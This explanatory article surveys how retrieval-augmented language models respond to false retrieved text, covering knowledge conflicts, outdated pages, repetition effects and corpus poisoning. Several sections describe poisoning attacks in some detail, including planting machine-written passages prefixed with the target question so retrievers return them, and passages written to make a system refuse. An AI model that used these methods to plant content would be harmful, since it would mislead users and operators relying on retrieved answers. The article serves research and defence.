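# How language models respond to false claims in retrieved text: reliance on context, repetition, persuasion and abstention

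## What can happen when a model is shown a false document?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search component with a language model. The search component fetches relevant documents, and the language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Web search assistants now work this way, as do many customer-service bots and company help desks. Their operators can correct or extend the answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

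Retrieval can put a false document into a model's input just before it answers. Given the same document, one model repeats the false claim, another gives the answer it learned in training, and a third declines to answer.

### From question to answer

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) uses the example of asking how many episodes are in season 4 of *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23.

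Before any question arrives, the operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages, and a program converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever then converts each question into a vector, compares it with the stored vectors and returns the closest passages, five of them in the experiments of Zhurekbay and colleagues. Pages with the right and wrong episode counts are equally relevant to a question about that count, so a plain score of similarity to the question can't be used to separate them.

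Software then puts the passages and the question into a single prompt. The passages in that prompt are the retrieved context, and the language model that reads the prompt and writes the answer is the generator. In symbols:

a = G(q, R_k(q, K))

The retriever *R* picks *k* passages out of the corpus *K*, and the generator *G* produces the answer *a* from those passages and the question *q*. Many systems add steps. For instance, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that re-orders the matches before they enter the prompt. The retriever still finds the passages, and the generator still writes the answer. If one of the five retrieved passages gives the number of episodes as 24, whether the user reads 23 or 24 depends on the generator.

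A generator's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from training alone. The name refers to its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking a question without supplying any documents and recording the "closed-book" answer. The generator still draws on parametric knowledge when documents are present. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

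A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the retrieved context and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two retrieved passages. If the model's closed-book answer is 23 and a passage gives 24, the passage conflicts with parametric knowledge. If another passage gives 23, the two passages also conflict. *MillStone* (2025) cites a survey by Xu and colleagues that adds a third kind, contradictions within parametric knowledge, which appear when rewording a question changes the closed-book answer. The closed-book answer is therefore a less reliable baseline than it seems. For an obscure fact, the model may have no closed-book answer, and so no parametric knowledge that conflicts with the false passage.

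### Where false text comes from

Some false statements in documents are honest mistakes. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a language-model tool to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The tool flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The researchers estimate from this that at least 3.3% of facts (plus or minus 1.7 points) conflict with another statement somewhere in Wikipedia. This figure measures contradictions rather than errors, since the sampled fact may be the correct one of the pair. In a separate collection built from well-maintained articles, more than half of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, as would happen if one passage gave an episode count of 23 and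 another gave 24.

Other pages were true when they were written. A 2023 legal guide telling readers to expect American courts to defer to federal agencies was correct until the Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in 2024. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and platform rules, each with dated official sources for the old and new positions. In tests on *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, retrievers returned outdated documents more than half the time, and those documents harmed the answers far more than merely distracting passages did.

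A poisoned passage is text that someone deliberately writes or alters to support a false answer, called the planted answer, and places where a retriever may find it. The attacker needs no access to the model. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attacker can edit a Wikipedia page, post fake news or run a malicious website, and an insider can add a file to a company's own collection. The paper's running example is a short invented news item in which Tim Cook has left Apple to lead OpenAI. In a harmless real case, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, based on a championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not.

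The generator receives false documents as plain text, with no label for the author's intent. Their origin still affects the outcome because different causes leave different traces in the text. An outdated page may carry an old date, an honest mistake usually appears among correct statements, and a planted passage is the only kind whose author may have tailored the wording to the question. Benchmarks therefore tend to separate these causes. *ConflictBank* (2024), for example, distinguishes conflicts caused by misinformation from those caused by change over time.

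### Four outcomes

Once the passage with "24" is in the context, the generator's reply falls into one of four groups.

- Override: it answers 23, correctly, despite the passage.
- Echo: it answers 24, the planted answer.
- Some other wrong answer: it says 22, perhaps because the conflicting material disturbed an answer it would otherwise have got right.
- Abstention: it declines to answer, or writes that the evidence does not settle the number.

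Few experiments report all four outcomes, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count correct and planted answers separately. When they ran the attack of Zou and colleagues on Natural Questions, 27% of the answers were correct and 62% were the planted one. The remaining 11% combines abstentions and other errors. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 20% were correct and 65% were the planted answer. Most of the remaining 15% was probably some form of non-answer, since each question has only two possible answers.

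Ahmed and colleagues instead take the questions that a model answers correctly without documents, add an outdated document, and count every answer that stops being correct. This is a sensible measure of harm, but it does not distinguish answers that repeat the document's false claim from unrelated mistakes and unclear replies. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those from poisoning experiments, even where both are called poisoning.

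Of the possible outcomes, abstention's value depends most on the circumstances. When a model abstains, the user avoids a false answer but also misses a true one that the model may well have been able to give. An attacker may even want the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested passages written to make the system refuse to answer, and one such attack worked on 85% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions.

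### Why models follow the document

A model that repeats a false claim from a document is not necessarily malfunctioning, because operators add retrieval so that documents can change its answers. Lewis and colleagues presented this as a strength. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first using the 2016 Wikipedia and then, without retraining, the 2018 version. With the 2016 documents, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 documents, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with 2018 documents and to 4% for 2018 leaders with 2016 documents.

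The same results also reveal a vulnerability, because anyone who controls the document collection controls most of the answers. The principle applies to current chat models, but the figures do not, because the generator in that experiment was small by present standards and its developers had trained it specifically to answer from retrieved passages. Context reliance, meaning how readily a model replaces its closed-book answer with one from the retrieved context, lets a system pick up last week's change of policy, but attackers exploit the same property.

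Ahmed and colleagues tested four openly available models with up-to-date and outdated documents that were matched in format but supported different recommendations. The models followed the up-to-date document in 97 to 100% of trials. The outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of a Llama model's previously correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The first figure may be so high partly because an up-to-date document often agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. That doesn't fully explain it, because without documents the smaller Qwen model was right on only 61% of the recent medical reversals, which left many answers for a current document to correct.

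A model that ignored retrieved documents entirely could not be misled by false ones, but it would also gain nothing from retrieval. The difficulty is in following a document only when it is reliable, since the text alone often gives little evidence of that. Lewis and colleagues conceded that no external source, including Wikipedia, is ever likely to be entirely factual.

### Retrieval, answering and the choice of answer

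Researchers usually measure a poisoning attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the output contains the planted answer. Zou and colleagues check whether the planted answer appears as a string in the output, so replies that mention it only to reject it also count as successes.

An ASR is the product of three quantities that have rather little to do with each other:

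P(planted answer) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model answers, given retrieval) × P(it gives the planted answer, given that it answers)

The first factor depends on the retriever and on the competing passages in the corpus. The second is whether the model answers at all, and only the third is about whether it gives the planted answer or a different one. Mu and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues before them, count an attack as successful only if the passage reaches the context and then causes the wrong answer. The formula splits the second of these conditions in two because an attack can fail either when the model answers correctly or when it doesn't answer.

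The made-up example below shows why the split is useful. Someone plants one passage for each of 100 questions, and the retriever returns it for 80 of them. For simplicity, neither model gives any wrong answer except the planted one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the passage in the context | 80 | 80 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 0 |
| Echoes | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides | 20 | 60 |
| Calculation | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 |
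| ASR | 20% | 20% |

These two models would tie in a ranking by ASR, but a user would find them quite different. When Model A answers one of the 80 questions, it is wrong half the time, while Model B is wrong a quarter of the time and gives three times as many correct answers. Forbidding abstention would also affect them differently. If Model A then split its 40 former abstentions between true and planted answers in the same proportion as its other answers, its echoes would rise from 20 to 40 and its ASR would double, while Model B's ASR would not change. A better retriever that kept out half of the poisoned passages would halve the ASR of both models without changing how either responds to the passages that remain.

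### The experiment that made the threat concrete

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested how often planted passages could make a model give a false answer. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, they chose a false answer and had GPT-4 write five passages of about 30 words supporting it, redrafting each passage until a model given only that passage gave the false answer. In the simpler version of the attack, they put the question itself in front of each passage so that the retriever would rate it a close match. They then added the five passages to a database of 2.7 million genuine ones. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, 97% of responses contained the false answer. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and three sets of questions, this version succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time.

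These figures are historical, and they are high partly because of the experiment's design. The system retrieved five passages per question, the attackers had supplied five, and on Natural Questions poisoned text filled about 96% of the places in the context. The generator therefore saw almost no evidence against the wrong answer. In the formula, the first factor was close to 1, and the other two describe a model whose documents nearly all gave the wrong answer.

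The formula does not account for cases in which a model would have given the planted answer without the passage, but the experiment shows roughly how common these are. One of the other attacks tested for comparison produced texts that the retriever never returned. Its ASR was 1 to 2%, which is about how often these models give the chosen false answer without seeing a planted text.

The attack succeeded much less often when Zhang and colleagues repeated it on a version of Natural Questions to which they had added more passages with the correct answer. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and the poisoned share of the context fell from 96% to 48%. Most of the drop in success came from the generator, which had correct passages to read beside the false ones, rather than from weaker retrieval of poisoned text. If poisoned text filled 48% of the places on average, at least 48% of the questions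 had some of it in the context. The generator therefore gave the planted answer in at most 23% of those cases (0.11 divided by 0.48), compared with at least 62% before.

Zhurekbay and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack with one poisoned passage instead of five, which makes the attacker's task harder. They tested eight mostly newer models, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The attack success rate ranged from 25% to 73%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Because both the number of passages and the models differed from the original test, improvements in the models alone can't explain the difference in results.

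## When does a model follow the document rather than what it already knows?

A single false passage changes a model's answers to some questions but not others, even when the model could answer all of them correctly without the passage. The first experiments on this suggested that models mostly stick with what they learned in training. Experiments two years later suggested nearly the opposite, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made their false passages.

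### Swapped names and freshly written passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program that found the answer to a question in a genuine passage and replaced every mention of it with another name, date or number. In one example, the program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

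The generator was T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained further on Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and then computed a "memorization ratio":

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. "Germany" counts towards p_o, "Taiwan" counts towards p_s, and any other reply is left out of the ratio.

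The ratio was 29.5% on questions that T5 had seen in training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. T5 therefore gave answers it already knew, rather than following the document, mostly on familiar material. Larger versions of T5 did this more often, with the ratio on familiar questions rising from under 15% for the smallest to at least 50% for the largest.

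T5's reliance on passages depended partly on its training. When the researchers trained it with poorly matched passages, which often lacked the answer, it ignored the altered passages in the test more often. Adding altered passages to the training set reduced the ratio on familiar questions to below 3%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models often stuck to what they already knew because the false passages were made by swapping one name for another. In their example, a program changes "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the rest of the sentence, including a mention of the Washington Monument, still points to the old answer. ChatGPT gave that answer despite instructions to answer from the evidence. The problem was mostly these leftover facts rather than bad grammar. Human graders for Longpre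 and colleagues had found 84% of passages with comparable swaps fluent, against 98% of the original passages.

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first had each of eight models answer questions and write out the background to each answer. Asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, a model might answer Demis Hassabis. They then picked a rival answer of the same kind, such as Jeff Dean, for ChatGPT's passage to support. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, which happened in 2 to 17% of cases on one of the two question sets. For the remaining questions, each model chose between its original answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

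The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, largely kept their closed-book answers when names in the passage were swapped. They readily switched when a freshly written passage was the only evidence. When given one passage supporting each answer, they tended to keep their own answers.

These results are compatible with those of 2021. Xie and colleagues found that newer models also kept their remembered answers when tested with swaps, so the newer models alone can't explain the change in results. In the 2021 results, models also rarely kept their remembered answers on unfamiliar questions. "Memory" in that work mostly meant answers T5 had been trained on from the same question set, whereas the later experiment used what the models had learned from general training.

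The comparison between swapped and written passages does not show whether coherence or apparent evidence persuaded the models. A passage written from scratch is more coherent than an edited one, but it may also contain more apparent evidence. For example, one of the false passages names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the official website of the French government.

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that used several passages per question. When edits left some passages without support for any answer, the models largely ignored the edits and still gave a candidate name from the text. In that case, the models seem to have relied more on finding a suitable name than on what the sentences around it stated.

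### Confidence and distance

A model's confidence in the answer it gives without the document, and the distance between that answer and the document's claim, both help to predict whether the model will adopt the claim. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied both factors in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and they altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names with increasingly odd ones, changing Miami to Fort Lauderdale, then to an invented city called Marisole, then to "Miameme".

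One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. With the document, it gave these answers:

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the correct dose | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
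| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the unaltered document, but made a more dangerous one when the document said 45 mg. When the document said 3 mg or 300 mg, the model went back to its own answer. Across the benchmark, models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the original. This tendency doesn't predict every case, since GPT-4o also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is.

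As a language model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, counting a high probability as high confidence. In all six subject areas, the models followed the document less often when this probability was higher.

The evidence for distance is stronger than the evidence for confidence because the researchers could compare the same question at several distances, whereas the model's confidence depended on the question. A model is probably most confident about facts that appear often in its training text, and those facts may differ from obscure ones in other ways that also affect the outcome.

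Longpre and colleagues had already found an effect similar to that of distance. When they replaced a number or date with text of another type, such as a person's name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

This behaviour is reasonable. If a document differs slightly from a figure the model only half remembers, the model may well be wrong, whereas a tenfold difference more likely comes from an error in the document. But it makes models most vulnerable to false claims that are nearly right. Many honest mistakes are nearly right, such as the off-by-one numbers common among Wikipedia's contradictions, and an attacker can choose a planted answer that is too.

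The models differed a good deal in how they responded to a false document when their closed-book answer was correct. The last column of the table below covers cases where the document was right and the model's closed-book answer was wrong.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the false claim | Gave neither | Followed a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% | 90% |
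| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 79% |

Only the two OpenAI models overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's summary states this rate for models in general. Claude Opus did so half as often as GPT-4o, but the two were equally good at accepting a correction. A model can therefore resist false documents and still accept true ones, at least when some of the false claims are far-fetched. Llama 3 adopted fewer false claims than GPT-4o, but it also kept fewer correct answers, because a quarter of its replies matched neither the document nor what it already knew.

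### True and false passages together

Retrieval may return a false passage alongside true ones. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four more documents with each question, the models adopted the false claim less often. Their overall accuracy still fell, because more of their answers matched neither the original document nor the answer they gave without any documents.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied how many of the retrieved passages were false. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 49. Only the questions a model answered correctly count in the next step, so its wrong answers there can't come from simple ignorance. Each model then answered with three passages, of which none, one,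 two or all three were false. The true passages came from a Wikipedia search, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones. The models were instructed to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

The table gives the share of previously correct answers that each model lost.

| Passages in the context | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 true | 38% | 42% |
| 2 true, 1 false | 42% | 48% |
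| 1 true, 2 false | 46% | 58% |
| 3 false | 57% | 56% |

Surprisingly, the models lost about two in five of their correct answers even when given ordinary Wikipedia passages (first row). Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search brought in incomplete or noisy passages, which nobody had selected by hand. Replacing all the passages with falsehoods increased the loss by only 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, so the last row alone would greatly overstate the effect of the false claims.

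The wrong answers also became more assertive when the passages were false, which the percentages don't show. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). For GPT-4o, the average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Because the scale ends at 2, the errors with true passages must have been mostly hedged and those with false passages mostly assertive. The published figures imply that assertive wrong answers rose from at most 5 of the 74 questions to at least 26. Much of the accuracy lost with true passages therefore came from the model hedging, whereas false passages led it to make confident errors. In one case, a model that had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

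The sample is small, and the confidence ratings rest on one person's judgement. Llama's apparent improvement from two to three false passages is a difference of one question.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested models on health questions, an area where developers have particular reason to train models against misinformation. They took 27 questions about general treatments and 22 about COVID-19 from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, along with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They then added documents that a language model had generated to mislead. The most damaging type came from giving a model only the question and the wrong position to defend.

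Six models answered with one document at a time. The table shows the share of correct answers to the general questions in neutral wording.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Document written to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
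| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The models barely differ in the last column. How the misleading document was written mattered far more than which model was tested, much as Xie and colleagues found. When the document was a helpful page with its factual claims reversed, GPT-4.1 still answered 34.5% of the questions correctly.

On the COVID-19 questions, the models answered 14 to 31% correctly after reading the most damaging type of document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had put more effort into training models on pandemic misinformation. Models being more confident about widely discussed facts would produce the same pattern, but the researchers didn't measure confidence.

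They then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful page alongside one misleading document. The user's question leaned towards the correct answer, so for a false claim it might read "I've heard that [claim]. I don't believe that. Right?" With no documents, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time on the general questions. The misleading document alone brought this down to 1.7%. Adding the helpful page recovered somewhat less than half of the lost accuracy, raising it to 39% when that page came first and 45% when it came second. The difference between the two orders is small enough to be chance.

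Accuracy depended heavily on the mix of misleading and helpful passages. It was about 4% when the context held eight misleading passages followed by two helpful ones, and 100% when it held eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. The eight misleading passages all supported the same answer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of repeated claims from the effect of having little true text.

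These results seem to conflict with the finding that models favour their original answer when given evidence for both sides. GPT-4.1 could already answer most of the questions correctly and was given a page supporting the correct answer, but it was still wrong more often than right. The difference may come from the supporting text. Xie and colleagues used background that the model had written in answer to the question. In the health study, the helpful pages were ordinary web pages, while the opposing text was written for that exact question.

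The user's wording also affected accuracy. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general questions correctly when the question presumed the right answer, and 66.7% when it presumed the wrong one. Adding a helpful page raised accuracy on the questions that presumed the wrong answer to 93%. With the most damaging type of document, accuracy was 1.7% for either wording.

### Outdated pages and their dates

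An outdated page is a harder test of judgement than an invented one, because it was once correct. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often such a page displaced a correct closed-book answer, first with a neutral prompt and then with an explicit instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. They tested the two smaller models with both prompts in all four subject areas. For the larger models, comparable figures are available only with the explicit instruction.

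| Model | Told to follow the document? | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 30% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 36% | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

The paper's headline range of 17 to 91% comes from the rows with the instruction. In those rows, a model that repeats the old advice is doing what its operator asked, so the range reflects obedience as well as credulity. The rows without the instruction better show the effect of an outdated page alone, though each cell is based on only 37 to 60 questions.

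Knowing a subject well did little to stop a model from following a wrong document. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject area correctly without documents, but when shown one outdated page, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It kept a larger share of its correct answers in law, where it abandoned 12 of 46, and in small samples on software and platform rules.

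In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, models made little use of dates when deciding whether to follow old evidence. The test took 50 reversals and showed each model the same old evidence twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old advice still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. A model that used the dates perfectly would always give the old answer for the earlier date and never for the later one, a gap of 100 points. The actual gaps were 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 12 for Qwen2.5-72B and 14 for Llama-3.1-70B.

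The researchers then added a sentence stating when the evidence stopped applying. The gap rose to 100 points for the large Qwen model and 94 for the large Llama model, but only to 18 and 30 for the small ones. The large models could apply a stated expiry date, but they rarely worked out from a publication date alone that the advice had expired. Readers often can't tell from the date either, because a page from 2015 may still be correct and one from last year may be out of date.

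Recognising an outdated page did not guarantee a correct answer either. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. When instructed to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions that it had answered correctly without documents. However, it also rejected 39 of the 87 current recommendations, so its labels did not reliably separate outdated recommendations from current ones.

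Dates can also help at an earlier stage, by influencing which document reaches the generator. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed rule that gives each document *d* a score for the question *q*:

s(d, q) = 0.5 · cos(d, q) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · I(d)

The term cos(d, q) is the similarity between the document and the question. The recency term r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one recommendation replacing another.

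Suppose a collection covers 2015 to 2025, and neither of two competing pages contains such language. An outdated page from 2018 has a similarity of 0.80 and scores 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A current page from 2025 has a similarity of 0.75 and scores 0.375 + 0.50 = 0.875, so it ranks higher. If someone swaps the two dates, the outdated page ranks higher, by 0.90 to 0.525. Pages on the same subject differ little in similarity, so the date usually determines which page ranks higher.

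In the experiments, each question had one current and two outdated documents in the collection, and Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o answered the questions on law and medicine. With correct dates, the rule lowered the rate of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10 points, to between 53 and 61%. With dates missing, the rate fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four comparisons and rose by about 1 point in the other. With wrong dates, the rule never selected the current document in any subject area, so it did worse than ordinary similarity search. The researchers measured how wrong dates affected document selection, but not how they affected answers. Wrong dates are the important case for deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can put any date on a page.

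### Where the choice takes place inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that turn a date into an answer. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the date the question was asked, copied the model's internal state at the date's position from one run into the other, and recorded how its preference between the old and current answers changed. If the copied state carries the relevant information, the model should respond in the second run as if it had been given the first run's date.

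Copying the state shifted the preference almost completely. In Llama-3.1-70B, the shift was 7.82 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), enough to multiply the odds between two options by about 2,500. In Qwen2.5-72B, it was 23.08 logits. The document's date was the same in both prompts, and copying the state there changed the preference by less than 0.05 logits in either model.

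The researchers then followed this information to the last position of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. In the Llama model, a clear effect appeared at layer 31 and reached three quarters of its full size by layer 39. In the Qwen model, it appeared at layer 55 and reached 80% by layer 63. At layers 31 and 55, nearly all of the effect came from attention, though the feed-forward blocks also contributed strongly in Qwen a few layers later.

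To find individual heads, Ahmed and colleagues screened every head on ten questions and retested the strongest on ten others. Eight of ten heads in Qwen and seven of fifteen in Llama passed the second test. The same heads also took part in ordinary date comparisons and in deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. The networks therefore seem to handle expiry dates with a general comparison mechanism, and the experiment found no component that specialises in trusting or distrusting documents. Ahmed and colleagues relate this result to earlier work, including Jin and colleagues (2024) and Minder and colleagues (2025), that traced behaviours to particular heads or internal states and changed the behaviours by intervening on them.

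The experiment covers a narrow version of the choice between document and memory. Each model answered only 20 questions by picking one of two printed options, and in all of these questions the date already changed the answer as it should.

When an outdated page displaces a correct answer, the internal evidence is less clear and comes from the two smaller models. The researchers estimated at each layer how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, with and without the page. The page made little difference in the first half of the network and a large one in the second half, which suggests that the answer is decided late. But copying the state from the run without the page into the last position of the prompt, at every layer, made the model favour the correct answer again in only 1 of 39 cases for Qwen and 2 of 37 for Llama. This is probably because the page was still in the context, so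 the model could draw on it again for each further word of the answer.

The size of the late-layer change also did not predict which answers would flip. In medicine, an instruction to follow the document more than doubled the rate of displaced answers in both models, but the late-layer change varied by only 5% in Llama and 16% in Qwen across the four versions of the prompt. This measurement therefore captured little of what the instruction changed in the models.

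## Does repeating a false claim make a model more likely to adopt it?

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, when college students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements that were repeated than to those that appeared only once, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

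If language models behave similarly, an attacker could gain from planting the same claim several times. Experiments that plant several false passages at once, such as those of Zou and colleagues, can't show whether repetition itself has an effect, because the extra passages also replace true ones.

### Copies, agreement and independent evidence

A repetition effect, in the strict sense, is a change in a model's answer when a claim appears again without new evidence or a new source. Several pages that make the same claim may be better evidence than one, depending on where each page got it. Suppose that three retrieved pages all say season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes. If three people counted the episodes separately, their agreement is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If one person posted the same page three times, the three posts are no better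 than one. If three websites each published the number without checking it, their agreement falls somewhere in between, depending on whether they copied each other.

Readers often can't tell from the text which case they are looking at. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies by comparing their five-word sequences. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. Among 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches, such as pages with the same login text.

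When three language models rewrote 200 of the articles, the program didn't link any of the rewrites to their originals. An ordinary search can therefore return one reporter's mistake several times, under different names and in different words, even if nobody planted it.

### Does familiarity raise a model's truth ratings?

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues ran a version of the human experiment on GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and collected ratings from 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32 that included 16 from the first. GPT-3 keeps no memory between prompts, so the prompt for the second round listed the earlier statements and ratings.

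The researchers described the effect of repetition on a six-point scale with this formula:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here *r* is a statement's average rating when new, and *r′* is its average when repeated. The offset is the change for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much that change depends on the starting rating. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was slightly negative for both. On GPT-3's fitted line, a statement rated 3.5 when new rose to about 4.0 when repeated, but one rated 5.5 rose only to about 5.7.

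Repetition did not significantly raise people's or GPT-3's ratings of interest, sentiment or importance. Griffin and colleagues included these ratings to rule out a mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes a statement seem better in every respect. This suggested that GPT-3, like people, responded to repetition as a sign of truth in particular. Repetition no longer raised truth ratings when participants rated a statement's truth both times.

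*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models on the same statements and found four different patterns. Each model played a social media user reading five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used ten sets of filler posts for each statement and ran each set three times, which gave 336,000 ratings in all.

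The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

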